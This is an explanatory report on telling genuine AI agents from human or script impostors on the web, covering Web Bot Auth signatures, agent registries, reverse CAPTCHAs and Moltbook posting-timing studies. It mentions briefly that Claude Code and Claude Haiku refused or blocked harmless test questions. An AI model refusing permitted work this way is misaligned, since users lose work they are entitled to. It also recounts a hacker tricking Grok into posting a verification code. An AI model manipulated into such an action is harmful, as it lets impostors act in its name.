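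The address check therefore works best for large companies' crawlers, which use fixed machines, and worst for personal agents, which are more likely to need a customer's account. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions on sites protected by the security company Arkose Labs carried no verified identity. A site that required one would have turned away almost every legitimate agent in that sample. In Abu-Fadel's report, 40% of the financial leaders said their main fear was losing customers by blocking legitimate assistants. An agent that signs its requests could prove its identity from any address.

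### What the measurements show about humans

Nearly all the mimics in these measurements appear to be scripts. A person could not enter 414,210 failed logins by hand in a week, and a program that requests the same files from every server doesn't need a language model to choose them. People wrote and launched the scripts, but they did not type the requests sent under ClaudeBot's name.

Anyone can change the user agent string in an ordinary browser's developer settings, and some people may do so to pose as an AI agent, perhaps to read an article that a newspaper shows to crawlers but not to people without a subscription. Such a person might send a few dozen requests, too few to notice among the millions that scripts send. HUMAN's method would count these requests as forged but wouldn't distinguish them from a script's. These figures therefore don't show how many humans pose as agents by name,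 and they don't rule out that many do.

The address check would catch a person who forged a crawler's name from a home connection, but not one who dictated a real agent's every move, because those requests would come from the agent operator's machines.

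## Signed requests and agent registries

The main scheme for signing agents' requests is Web Bot Auth, which engineers at Cloudflare and Google are developing through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. A signature is far harder to forge than an agent's name, but a person posing as an agent can still steal someone else's key, register a new one, or send requests through an agent that already signs its requests.

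### How a signed request works

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. Suppose a travel company runs an agent that visits hotel websites. The process has four steps:

1. The company generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a reserved location on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software chooses which parts to sign. It must include the hotel site's domain name or the full address of the page, along with the address of the key directory. It also adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a code derived from the public key, and a tag that marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature.
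3. The software signs all of this with the private key. It sends the signature in one header, the list of what the signature covers in a second, and the directory's address in a third.
4. The hotel site fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, finds the key that matches the code, and checks the signature and the expiry time. It keeps a copy of the directory for later requests.

If the check succeeds, the site knows that the sender of the original request held a key published at that address. The site can then allow, limit or block the address, much as it does with crawler names today. The company can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the address stays the same.

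A site can still misattribute a request if it stores every key it has seen in one list, without recording where each came from. A mimic could publish a key at its own address, wait for the site to store it, and then use it to sign a request that gives the travel company's address. The site would find a matching key and attribute the request to the travel company. The company couldn't prevent this by changing its keys, because the site would never fetch the company's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up each key together with its address.

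### Replaying a copied signature

Anyone who copies a signed request may be able to send it again, which is called replay. Encryption hides requests in transit, so they are more likely to leak from server logs or from the intermediary machines that handle requests for a site. A dishonest hotel site could not reuse the travel agent's signature at another hotel's site, because the signature covers the first hotel's domain name.

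At the same site, however, a signature that covers only the domain name and the directory's address is valid for any page and any content until it expires. An agent can narrow the signature's scope by also signing the page's path, the type of request and a digest (a short code that changes if the data changes) of any data it sends. These additions are optional, partly because most automated requests fetch pages without sending data.

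Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about one minute. A mimic who replays a fresh signature ten times a second can make 864,000 requests before a 24-hour expiry, but only 600 before a one-minute expiry. A short expiry therefore reduces n, the number of uses, in the forging condition.

A site can stop replay altogether by requiring a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once. The site records each nonce and rejects any request that repeats one. A large site has to share this record among its machines. The draft lets each site decide whether to do this. Rijo reports that Cloudflare doesn't check for repeated nonces, which is why it recommends such a short expiry.

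### What a valid signature leaves open

Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request. It supports an identity claim only as far as the web address. A site can reasonably hold OpenAI responsible if the address is on OpenAI's own domain, but if the domain is unfamiliar, the signature only lets the site recognize the same party next time.

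A signed request doesn't prove that the sender is an AI, because the standard doesn't require agents to be AI. Its definition of an agent includes as examples Chromium, the browser Google Chrome is based on, and curl, a small program that fetches a page when someone types a command.

The draft also leaves the control claim unsettled, since Meunier and Major place the way a user directs an agent outside its scope. After attending an IETF meeting on agent identity, Heather Flanagan wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that knowing which software made a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it.

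Many sites don't need to verify whether a visitor is a human or an AI agent. Cloudflare argues that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans", and that site owners mostly care about a visitor's behavior and intent. For a shop, a signature from a company it knows how to contact can be enough, but a forum that admits only AI agents needs something more, such as a test to distinguish them from humans.

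### Who signs and who checks

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and began accepting signatures for its Verified bots program that July. The IETF approved a working group in October 2025, and the group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026. The draft is still unfinished, although companies have used the protocol on live traffic for more than a year.

| Agent or service | What it signs |
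|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | its outbound requests |
| Google-Agent | a subset of its requests, as an experiment |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which runs agents for other companies | browser traffic, with a key belonging to the service |
| Meta's Muse and Meta-WebIndexer | a small share of requests, since about October 12, 2026 |

Meta did not announce that its Muse agent had begun signing some requests. Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed the signatures in traffic and described them on October 30 as a silent test that was growing. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) notes that, a day later, Meta's public documentation still described only address checks. DataDome can now validate Meta's signatures, but Segura warned that it still needs to recognize Muse by other technical traits because so few requests are signed.

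Most websites that check signatures leave the work to an intermediary such as Cloudflare, which checks requests across its network before they reach the site. Vercel and Shopify have also added support for signatures. Google advises sites to keep relying on IP address checks and to treat Google's own signatures as a supplement.

Signing only some requests greatly limits the scheme's use against impostors. Most genuine Muse requests are unsigned, so an impostor can leave out the signature and a site can't reject the request for lacking one. A valid signature can still help a genuine agent get in, but sites can't treat a missing signature as evidence of a fake until the operator signs every request and tells them that it does.

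### Payments and the customer behind the agent

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth to tell shops more than the address of an agent placing an order. The specification requires the agent's operator to register with Visa, which lets shops look up the operator's key in Visa's directory. Each signature includes a nonce to prevent replay and a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also send signed information that helps the shop recognize the customer and collect payment.

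The shop therefore learns that Visa has accepted the operator and that the agent claims to act for a particular customer. It doesn't learn whether a language model chose the product, though that matters little for a sale. Cloudflare (2025) announced that Mastercard and American Express would also use Web Bot Auth in their own schemes for shopping agents.

Outside payments, a site usually sees only the shared agent. If one Muse user tests stolen passwords, the site may have to choose between tolerating the attack and blocking everyone who uses Muse. Cloudflare has described the same problem with agent platforms in general, where a block can also affect honest users "who just want to order pizza".

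In November 2026 Cloudflare set out a way to separate these users. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a site can use a Hashed User ID to act against one account without affecting the agent's other users. A hash is a fixed-length code calculated from an input such as an account name, and the same input always gives the same code. Cloudflare's network generates the ID, so the site doesn't have to wait for Meta or OpenAI to supply one. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to develop open standards by which an agent could prove whom it works for, but didn't name the members.

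A per-user identifier lets a site penalize a cheat without penalizing other users. But it identifies an account, so it deters cheating only if accounts are hard to replace. The site also can't use it to tell whether the account's owner or an AI chose an action, because the identifier is the same in both cases.

Identifying agents can put their users' privacy at risk. Meunier and Major prefer keys that represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track. Flanagan worries that information exchanged to establish trust in an agent could let different services link the same person's activities. An agent's requests may also reveal a medical condition or a plan to change jobs, which a list of visited pages might not.

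Cloudflare has offered two partial answers. Its identity service gives users a permanent web address to assign to their agents, and users can stay pseudonymous (Fortune, 2026). Cloudflare has also proposed anonymous credentials, which let users prove something, such as having permission to make a request, without revealing who they are. The credentials would protect honest users better than a permanent identifier, but they would make it harder for a site to build a record of someone's conduct.

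### How a mimic gets a valid signature

With realistic computing power, no published method can forge a signature from a modern algorithm such as Ed25519, which the draft uses in its examples. If researchers found a weakness in one algorithm, an operator could switch to another and keep the same address. A mimic will therefore try to get its requests signed with a genuine key.

An agent signs each request with its private key, so the machines that run the agent must be able to reach the key or a service that signs with it. Keeping the key inside a hardware chip makes it harder to copy. If a thief steals the key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its directory, but the protocol has no way to notify sites. Each site continues to accept the stolen key until it refreshes its copy of the directory. The draft's example directory lets sites keep that copy for 24 hours.

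Suppose a mimic pays $20,000 for a stolen key and sends 100 requests a second for one day. Each of the 8.64 million requests costs less than a quarter of a cent, so even a very expensive key can be cheap per use. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy, but those mainly limit the replay of copied signatures. A thief who holds the key can keep signing new requests with the current time.

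**Registering a new key.** Anyone can buy a domain for a few dollars, publish a key there and start signing. The signatures are genuine and correctly identify the domain where the key is published. The mimic gains only if sites reward any valid signature or a registry vouches for the new address. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon one address and set up another. They designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognize them.

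A registry makes this route harder. Lee writes in *The age of agents* that Cloudflare vets bots that are transparent about who they are and what they do. A mimic could still behave well until Cloudflare approves it, or buy an operator that Cloudflare has already approved. Cloudflare responded to the general problem in October 2026 with *Continuous accountability for Verified bots*, which introduces a system that keeps checking whether approved bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them they have sent too many requests. That should catch an approved crawler that turns abusive, but it would not catch a well-behaved script posing as an AI agent, or a person who posts through one.

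The easiest route for a human posing as an agent is probably to use someone else's signed channel, since this doesn't require seeing a key. Browserbase rents out cloud browsers and compares its signature to a passport that helps customers' agents get into websites. A customer can control such a browser with a fixed script as well as with a language model. Amazon's AgentCore signs with the service's own key, so a site can't tell customers apart by the signature alone, although Amazon plans to offer separate keys.

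OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a feature that let users take over its remote browser, for example to enter a password themselves. If OpenAI signs requests during a takeover as it does at other times, a human with a subscription can pass as an agent, clicking through a website while every request carries a valid signature from OpenAI.

The draft allows more than one signature on a request, so an agent could sign first and the browser host could then add its own. The two signatures would show that the host forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorized the host to act for it. Neither signature identifies who was instructing the agent. The companies running the agent and the browser may be able to tell from their own records, but the protocol gives them no way to report it.

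### Evidence from trust seals and code signing

Registries of trustworthy parties are older than AI agents, and some have attracted the people they were meant to exclude. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that charged them to certify their privacy practices. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared certified and uncertified sites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. By these ratings, 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites.

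Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer mostly attracts the people it was least meant for. An untrustworthy site has more to gain from a seal than a site that visitors already trust. If the issuer checks very little, the seal is about equally hard for both kinds of site to get, so it lacks the difference in difficulty that makes a degree informative in Spence's model. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had stricter requirements, and its certified sites were slightly more trustworthy than others.

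The comparison isn't entirely fair to TRUSTe, because a site could follow its privacy policy and still send too much email. But TRUSTe's checks were weak. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

Code signing is closer to Web Bot Auth because it uses the same kind of cryptography. Windows gives fewer warnings about a program if a recognized publisher has signed it. A developer becomes a recognized publisher by proving a legal identity to a certificate authority, a company that issues certificates linking names to public keys. *Certified Malware* (Doowon Kim, Bum Jun Kwon and Tudor Dumitraș, 2017) identified 189 malicious programs with valid signatures, made with 111 different certificates. Most of the certificates appeared to have come from legitimate developers whose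 keys had been stolen. Criminals had obtained others by impersonating real companies or setting up shell companies. The issuers had not revoked 84 of the 111 certificates.

Criminals then began buying certificates instead. *Issued for Abuse* (Kristián Kozák, Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2018) found that by 2017 malware authors were relying more on underground sellers than on stealing keys or applying for certificates themselves. The security company Recorded Future reported in 2018 that prices ran from about $300 for a basic certificate to $1,599 for one that required stricter identity checks and came with a good reputation in Windows. In a test of one malicious program, eight antivirus products detected the unsigned version, but only two detected the signed one.

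The stricter checks made forgery more expensive but not unprofitable. A $1,599 certificate used against 10,000 computers costs about 16 cents per computer. A similar market could develop for registered agent identities if they become valuable enough. Registries could then use the asking price to estimate K, the cost of obtaining a forgery.

Websites have one advantage over Windows. A malicious program can remain on a computer, and its signature can remain valid, long after someone discovers the theft. A website can accept or refuse each request, so it can block a bad agent as soon as its operator learns of the problem. TRUSTe's experience suggests that it is harder to get a registry to keep checking the agents it lists.

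### Who controls the registry

Critics object that registries create gatekeepers. Agent Community calls Cloudflare's program "centralized and curated" because operators have to apply, follow its policies and send enough traffic to qualify. The traffic requirement could exclude new agents, which may need access to websites before they can attract the users who generate traffic. Cloudflare also helps write the protocol and sells the filters that block unregistered agents. Its influence may be growing. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google, Shopify and browser makers support PACT, another Cloudflare protocol for establishing trust in agents.

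Web Bot Auth itself does not need a registry. Meunier and Major designed it to work between an agent and a website with no earlier relationship. Any operator can publish a key, and any site can fetch it, check the signature and keep its own record of how that agent behaves. They also write that an unsigned request is not evidence of bad intent. Cloudflare has published a registry format that others can use, so a site could choose among several registries.

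This answers the objection to the protocol better than the objection to how companies use it. A small site that sees an unfamiliar agent once a month will never build up a useful record of its own, and will probably accept whatever list its security provider supplies. A list open to everyone wouldn't help that site much, because a mimic could join as easily as a genuine agent. A registry has to vet agents to be informative, and that vetting gives its owner the power to exclude them.

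Who pays for the vetting may affect whether a registry approves too many applicants or too few. TRUSTe was paid by the sites it certified, so it had a reason to approve them. Cloudflare earns much of its money from the websites it protects, which gives it a reason to be strict but little reason to care about a small developer it wrongly rejects. Competing registries would give that developer somewhere else to apply, but they might compete by lowering their standards. A published admission policy and a right of appeal would address wrongful rejections more directly, without making it easier for mimics to get in.

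## Tests meant to admit only AI

A site can use a reverse CAPTCHA to admit only AI agents, since it can't rely on signatures for this. An agent should be able to finish the test in seconds, and a person should not. In February 2026, Moltbook introduced one that requires an account to solve a math problem about lobsters, written in scrambled text, when it submits a post.

The existing tests can probably stop most people working unaided, and the better ones stop most simple scripts. None can stop a person who has a language model solve the test and then takes over. At typical prices, passing this way probably costs a fraction of a cent.

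### Puzzles that any script can solve

The earliest reverse CAPTCHAs mostly required fast, exact calculation. Product Hunt's *Clawptcha* describes a test that gives visitors half a second to compute a hash and five seconds to find prime factors. Humanproof, released in February 2026, allows three seconds for tasks such as finding the primes in a list of several hundred numbers. By its own estimate, this would take a person at least ten minutes. Visitors who pass receive a token valid for 24 hours.

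No one can do this by hand in three seconds, but ordinary programs could do it long before language models existed. Xu and colleagues reviewed five such projects, including Humanproof, and concluded that a ten-line script could solve any of their challenges. Hashing is a particularly odd test for a language model, because models are unreliable at long exact calculations. An agent would normally pass by writing and running a short program, and a script posing as an agent can run the same program directly.

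One of the five, Agent Captcha, hides its calculations in instructions written in ordinary English. A script has to extract the numbers and operations first, but Xu and colleagues think a simple parser could do this. All these tests show that a visitor is automated, which doesn't help a service that wants to keep scripts out.

### Browser Use's scrambled math

Browser Use, which runs cloud browsers for AI agents, tried a test that involved some reading and let an agent open a free account without a human. According to its documentation, the agent requested a challenge, solved a math problem and sent back the answer to two decimal places. The agent received an API key after one correct answer.

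According to Secilmis in *Prove You Are a Robot*, the company's software generated each problem by randomly picking a problem type, a set of numbers and a language, then spelling the numbers in that language. It also alternated capital and lowercase letters, inserted stray symbols and broke up the spacing. One problem, about a bird flying back and forth between two trains approaching each other, used numbers in Toki Pona, an invented language in which "luka" means five.

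Programmers tried the test in lukasec's *Prove you are a robot*, an April 2026 thread on the forum Hacker News. One reader got a problem with Chinese numerals and worked out that it asked for the price of a $121 item at 20% off plus a $9 item at 8% off, which is $105.08. The reader needed a correction from an agent, but another reader pointed out that perhaps 100 million people could read such a problem easily. Some AI systems did worse. One reader's Claude Code refused the challenge as an apparent breach of its usage policy, and another reader's Gemma model went into an endless loop.

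Several readers objected that a human could paste the problem into a chatbot. lukasec replied that this was fine, since humans could also sign up through the website. The test was meant to stop scripts from collecting API keys in bulk.

It may not have done that well either. Each type of problem has a fixed formula. In the train problem, for example, the distance the bird flies is always its speed times the distance between the trains, divided by the trains' combined speed. A programmer who collected enough examples could write a script that removed the symbols, looked up the number words, recognized the type of problem and applied the formula.

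Browser Use retired the test in August 2026. Secilmis added a notice to the original post but gave no reason. According to the notice, people should create an API key themselves and give it to their agent, and agents with a cryptocurrency wallet can use x402, a standard for paying for web requests. A script could use either method, because Browser Use now relies on an account or a payment and no longer asks for evidence of AI.

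### Three linked passages

Xu and colleagues designed aCAPTCHA to test all three abilities in their definition of an agent (acting, reasoning and remembering) within a time limit. They chose reading comprehension because fixed programs are bad at it and because researchers have measured how fast people read, which lets a site calculate a suitable limit. Software can also generate the passages in bulk.

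The visitor receives a dense technical passage with a question and returns a short answer in a web request. If the answer is correct and on time, the site sends a second passage, which refers to the first only indirectly, with phrases such as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous", and may overturn the first passage's conclusion. A third passage draws on both. The links between passages test memory and stop a mimic from giving the three rounds to separate helpers at the same time.

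The passages are meant to defeat keyword searches. They describe every candidate answer in neutral terms, scatter the evidence across paragraphs and include an early, incorrect conclusion. In a published example, a laboratory report covers five enzymes, and a preliminary note attributes an anomaly to one called TYR_K3. The right answer is PFK1, the only enzyme whose unusual readings recurred in repeated tests.

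Even so, a keyword search might solve that example. The question is which enzyme's deviation "persisted across multiple independent replicates", and in the report PFK1 had "a persistent deviation across three independent replicate assays". The answer to another question is an alert tier, "amber", which comes right after the words "alert tier" in the report. Xu and colleagues didn't run any scripts against the test. They treated scripts as excluded by definition, because a fixed program cannot reason.

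The prototype had five subjects, each with four sets of three passages, and three possible questions for each passage. Xu and colleagues present the resulting 540 possible sessions as protection against reused answers. But the sessions draw on only 180 questions (5 × 4 × 3 × 3), so a mimic could have a model answer them all once and give the list to a script. Xu and colleagues recommend replacing passages regularly, so a site would need a steady supply of new ones.

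Xu and colleagues tested the prototype on Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, with a limit of 15 seconds per round. The agent took a median of 7.1 seconds. In 18 of 20 sessions, no round went over the limit, which they describe as a 90% pass rate.

That figure measures only speed. Twenty complete sessions would have produced 60 rounds, but the trial had only 47 because a session ended at the first wrong answer. A session that ends early misses at most two rounds, so the 13 missing rounds mean that at least seven sessions failed. The agent therefore passed at most 13 of 20, or 65%. A site that let agents try again would also give mimics extra attempts.

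### How long a human would need

No people took the test. Xu and colleagues calculated a minimum time from published measurements of how fast people read, react and type. For a passage of L tokens and an answer of A tokens, the minimum in seconds is

L/5 + 0.35 + A/0.9

The first term is the time to read the passage at 5 tokens a second, the second is the time to make a simple choice, and the third is the time to type the answer at 0.9 tokens a second. A 1,000-token passage and a 5-token answer give 200 + 0.35 + 5.6, or about 206 seconds. The prototype's passages averaged 682 tokens, so with a 10-token answer the minimum is about 148 seconds, nearly ten times the limit.

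Xu and colleagues also simulated 500 human attempts, adding time for rereading and reasoning, and got a median of about 250 seconds. They estimate that any time limit between 16 and 89 seconds would be long enough for over 95% of agent sessions and too short for over 95% of humans.

The formula gives a true minimum only if a person has to read the whole passage. Someone who reads the question first and searches the page for "alert tier" might find "amber" within 15 seconds. Doing that three times in a row would be much harder, especially when later questions depend on earlier answers. The limit therefore probably excludes nearly everyone working alone, though Xu and colleagues acknowledge they need a trial with people to confirm this.

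Unlike an ordinary CAPTCHA, this part of the test should get stronger as AI improves, because faster models widen the gap between an agent's reading time and a person's.

### Running scripts against the test

Two of the same researchers, Xu and Li, did run scripts against the challenges they designed for *Proof-of-Agentness*. These challenges also test reading comprehension, but the site generates new facts each time by filling in the blanks in private report templates with random names and values. Each question comes with a small function that computes the answer directly from those values, so only the visitor has to work it out from the text.

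In one example, a 624-word laboratory report gives IC50 values for six substances. (IC50 is the concentration needed to cut a biological activity in half.) The task is to say which of two receptors, GABA-A or CXCR4, has the higher value. The report lists 0.14 micromolar for GABA-A and 8.35 for CXCR4 in consecutive sentences, among many unrelated measurements, so the answer is CXCR4. The site takes about a third of a millisecond to generate a challenge and check the answer.

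Xu and Li gave 100 such questions to two scripts and eight language models, most of them small and fast. The models answered 772 of 800 correctly, or 96.5%. Two models got everything right, and the weakest scored 85%. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost two points because its safety filter blocked questions about food safety.

One script looked for words from the question, picked an answer from the nearby text, and scored 21%. The other used fixed patterns to extract facts such as "receptor X has value Y" and scored 4%.

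Some of the first script's success may have been luck. Twenty of the questions offered a choice between two named things, so a program that picked at random would get about ten right. Xu and Li suggest screening out questions that simple scripts can answer, which should lower the score. But both scripts were basic, and a mimic with money at stake would write a better one, especially after seeing enough challenges to reconstruct the templates.

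A 21% success rate is a serious weakness if a site allows repeated attempts. If the questions are independent, the script has about a 51% chance of passing at least once in three tries (1 − 0.79³) and about a 91% chance in ten.

Requiring three correct answers in a row, as aCAPTCHA does, has the opposite effect:

| Visitor | One question | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models, on average | 96.5% | 90% |
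| Weakest model | 85% | 61% |
| Script that searches nearby text | 21% | 0.9% |
| Script that extracts facts by pattern | 4% | 0.006% |

These figures assume that each question is independent and no harder than the last. The better script would still pass once in about 108 attempts, and at three milliseconds per answer, those attempts would take less than a second of computing. The site therefore also has to limit attempts, which is difficult if a visitor can return under a new name or address.

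### Handing the test to a model

A person can give the passage to a language model, return its answer and then use the site by hand. Relaying the test this way doesn't require a clever script or fast reading. One reader in the Hacker News thread suggested calling the test "prove you are a robot, or have access to one".

One of Xu and colleagues' two replies is that a human who takes part in any step will be too slow. That is true of a person who reads the passage, but their own formula suggests it may not be true of one who only copies it. By that formula, a person who skips the reading needs about 6 seconds to decide on and type a five-token answer. The models in Xu and Li's experiment had median response times of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, which brings the total to about 7 to 12 seconds and leaves 3 to 8 seconds of a 15-second limit for copying the passage into a chatbot. Pasting the answer instead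 of typing it would save a few more seconds.

A person can avoid the time pressure by writing a short program that sends each passage to a model and returns its answers. Under the other argument, this program is itself an agent, since anything that completes the whole test unaided is one by definition.

This answers the objection only if the site's operator wants to know what solved the test. The helper program may well count as an agent for the few seconds it runs, but the site then gives a session or an API key to whoever controls that program, and this may be a person who does everything else by hand. The argument therefore defends the type claim for later actions only by redefining the problem, and it doesn't address the control claim.

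How much relaying matters depends on the site. Browser Use wanted only to keep out scripts, so a person relaying its test to a chatbot did it no harm. Moltbook's appeal depends on AI writing the posts, so relaying defeats the purpose of its test. Requiring a new answer with every post doesn't help much, because a person can spend an hour writing the post and have a program solve the puzzle when they submit it.

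A site could apply the time limit to the message itself by sending an unpredictable prompt and demanding a full reply within seconds. That would stop a person from typing the reply, though they could still tell a model in advance what position to take. It would also work only in live exchanges, such as negotiations between agents, and not in a forum where agents choose their own subjects.

Ordinary CAPTCHAs have the same weakness, and Xu and Li compare relaying to the services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs for bots. But a person relaying a reverse CAPTCHA needs only a language model, which many people already have on their phones.

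Relaying can require even fewer resources when agents test each other. Xu and colleagues propose that two agents meeting for the first time could each write a challenge for the other, without a central authority. A mimic in contact with two agents could give each one the other's challenge and pass the answers back. The mimic would pass both tests without using a language model of its own. A round takes 7 seconds and the limit is 15 seconds, which would leave plenty of time to forward the messages.

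### What a pass costs

If a human posing as an AI agent can always get a model to take the test, the test's main effect is to make entry cost money. Xu and Li's challenges used an average of 1,647 tokens, nearly all of them for reading the report. They don't give a price, but if a small model costs $0.50 per million tokens, a pass costs about a twelfth of a cent.

This cost is K in the forging condition, and the mimic can spread it over every action the pass allows. At 1,000 actions per pass, the cost per action is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. If a site used these challenges with a token that lasted 24 hours, like Humanproof's, a script sending one request a second could make 86,400 requests on a single pass. The passes for a million requests would then cost the mimic about one cent. If nobody detects and penalizes the script, almost any privilege is worth more than that.

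The site could require a new answer for every action, which would raise the cost of a million requests to about $825. But an agent that needed 20 requests to book a hotel would then have to solve 20 challenges. A typical model takes 1.4 to 6.1 seconds to solve each one, which would add roughly half a minute to two minutes to the booking. Xu and Li acknowledge that limiting what a script can do after passing once conflicts with sparing genuine agents repeated challenges.

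Passing the test gets cheaper whenever inference does. A site can respond with longer passages or more rounds, but genuine agents pay for those too. In Spence's job market model, a degree is informative because less productive workers find it harder to earn. The test doesn't separate scripts from agents in this way, because a script that calls a model pays the same price per test as an agent does. The script may even pay less overall by avoiding inference for the rest of its visit.

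Sites that only want to make bulk requests require more computation can use an older method called proof of work, which makes each visitor's computer search for a number that meets some condition. Finding the number takes much longer than checking it. The site can set the difficulty as high as it likes, and the visitor doesn't need a language model. A reading test adds evidence that the visitor had access to a model at that moment, but this evidence becomes less informative as more people and programs have one.

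The price of calling a language model does little to protect Browser Use's free accounts. In the Hacker News thread, a reader asked what would stop someone who used to write simple scripts from calling a model a thousand times. At the assumed price, and if Browser Use's puzzles took as many tokens as Xu and Li's, a thousand accounts would cost about 80 cents. If each account were worth even 5 cents to its owner, together they would be worth $50.

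## Behavioural traces of human control

A person who uses a model to pass a reverse CAPTCHA may still behave differently from an agent afterwards. People sleep, lose interest and scroll back up a page, while an agent on a timer can run at the same interval day and night. Researchers have looked for such differences in the timing of posts on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, and in how visitors browse websites. Their methods are much better at detecting software than at identifying who is directing it.

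### How a human could post on Moltbook

Matt Schlicht, chief executive of Octane AI, launched Moltbook in late January 2026. Moltbook's agents ran mainly on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer, connects a language model to messaging apps and carries out tasks. Schlicht said AI had written all of the site's code.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joined Moltbook. The agent registered with a single request that needed no password or key. Its owner then claimed it by email and by posting a code from Moltbook on X, which tied the agent to somebody's X account. Nothing in this process checked whether a language model would write the agent's posts.

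Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who tested Moltbook's security, used the verification procedure to impersonate Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Field (2026), in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, O'Reilly tricked Grok into posting a Moltbook code on its X account. This verified a Moltbook account called Grok-1, which was linked to Grok's real X account but controlled by O'Reilly.

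The site's database had a much larger hole. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database limits what each visitor can see, but Moltbook had set no limits. Wiz could read every registered agent's API key, which was enough to post as any of them, and could also edit existing posts. O'Reilly had found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media reported that it let anyone take control of the site's agents. Moltbook closed the last of the holes about three hours after Wiz reported the first, but humans could still register an agent account and post from it by hand without a stolen key.

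The database listed about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. Moltbook did not limit registrations, so one person could create millions of accounts with a simple program. The ratio is evidence of bulk registration, but it reveals little about who wrote the posts, because most of the accounts never posted. Li counted only 55,932 authors in the site's first two weeks.

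### Tracing posts to their owners

The best evidence that humans wrote particular posts came from investigating them individually. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared a post calling for private spaces where humans could not watch the bots talk. MIT Technology Review later found that a human pretending to be a bot had written it (quoted in Business Today, 2026).

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into other widely shared posts about secret communication between AIs. Field reports that two came from agents whose owners were marketing messaging apps for AI. According to Li, some of the other screenshots Stewart checked showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

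An owner with an app to sell has a clear motive, but that doesn't show whether the owner wrote the post, asked the agent for one on the subject, or gave it standing instructions to promote the app. Investigating owners is also slow, and O'Reilly thought human authorship across the site was "close to impossible to measure", because Moltbook received each post through an API with no record of what had produced it.

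### Measuring the rhythm of posts

Li tried to measure human control using OpenClaw's heartbeat, a feature that wakes an agent at set intervals to check the forum and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that a human telling it when to post would make them less regular.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. Suppose two accounts each publish five posts in 16 hours:

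| | Hours between posts | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Account B | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 | 4 | 5.78 | 1.44 |

Li treated a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a value above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, so account A would count as autonomous and account B as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% fell below 0.5 and 54.8% above 1.0. The other 82% of authors had too few posts to classify.

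### Why an agent's posts can be irregular

An agent with a regular heartbeat may still post at irregular intervals, because it decides at each check whether it has anything to post. If it checks exactly on time and posts at each check independently with probability p, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its checks has a coefficient of 0.71, which is in Li's ambiguous band. It has to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous.

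Interruptions raise the figure further. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, so an agent might post every hour from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and then stop because its owner has closed the laptop. Each day would have 15 one-hour intervals and one nine-hour interval, for a coefficient of 1.29. Li's method would class this agent as human-influenced even if its owner never influenced what it posted.

Moltbook also went offline for about 44 hours, starting on January 31, because of the exposed database. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the rest of the two weeks would have 73 intervals of 4 hours and one of 44. If Li's calculation counts the outage as an interval, the agent would score 1.02 and fall just inside the human-influenced group.

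The length of the heartbeat is uncertain too. Li gives a minimum of four hours between checks, while Zerhoudi and colleagues quote Moltbook instructions for agents to check every 30 minutes. Agents in Li's autonomous group published a median of 11.3 posts a day. Checking every four hours would allow only six posts a day unless agents posted more than once per check, so many of them probably checked more often.

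Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing where a human could not have been typing. Of the 100 most active accounts still running in early March, 99 were irregular by the study's measure, with a coefficient above 0.7, yet the typical interval between an account's actions was under four minutes and often under one. One account performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. The timing was irregular because these accounts worked in rapid bursts separated by idle periods.

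The two studies aren't directly comparable. Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments, which Li left out, and the busiest accounts on a site are the most likely to be mass-posting programs. Zerhoudi's result still shows that irregular timing can come from automation as easily as from a person. The automation may not be an AI agent, either. The fastest language models in Xu and Li's reading tests took more than a second to answer, so an account that acts every hundredth of a second is either running many copies of a model at once or not using one.

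### How a human can keep time

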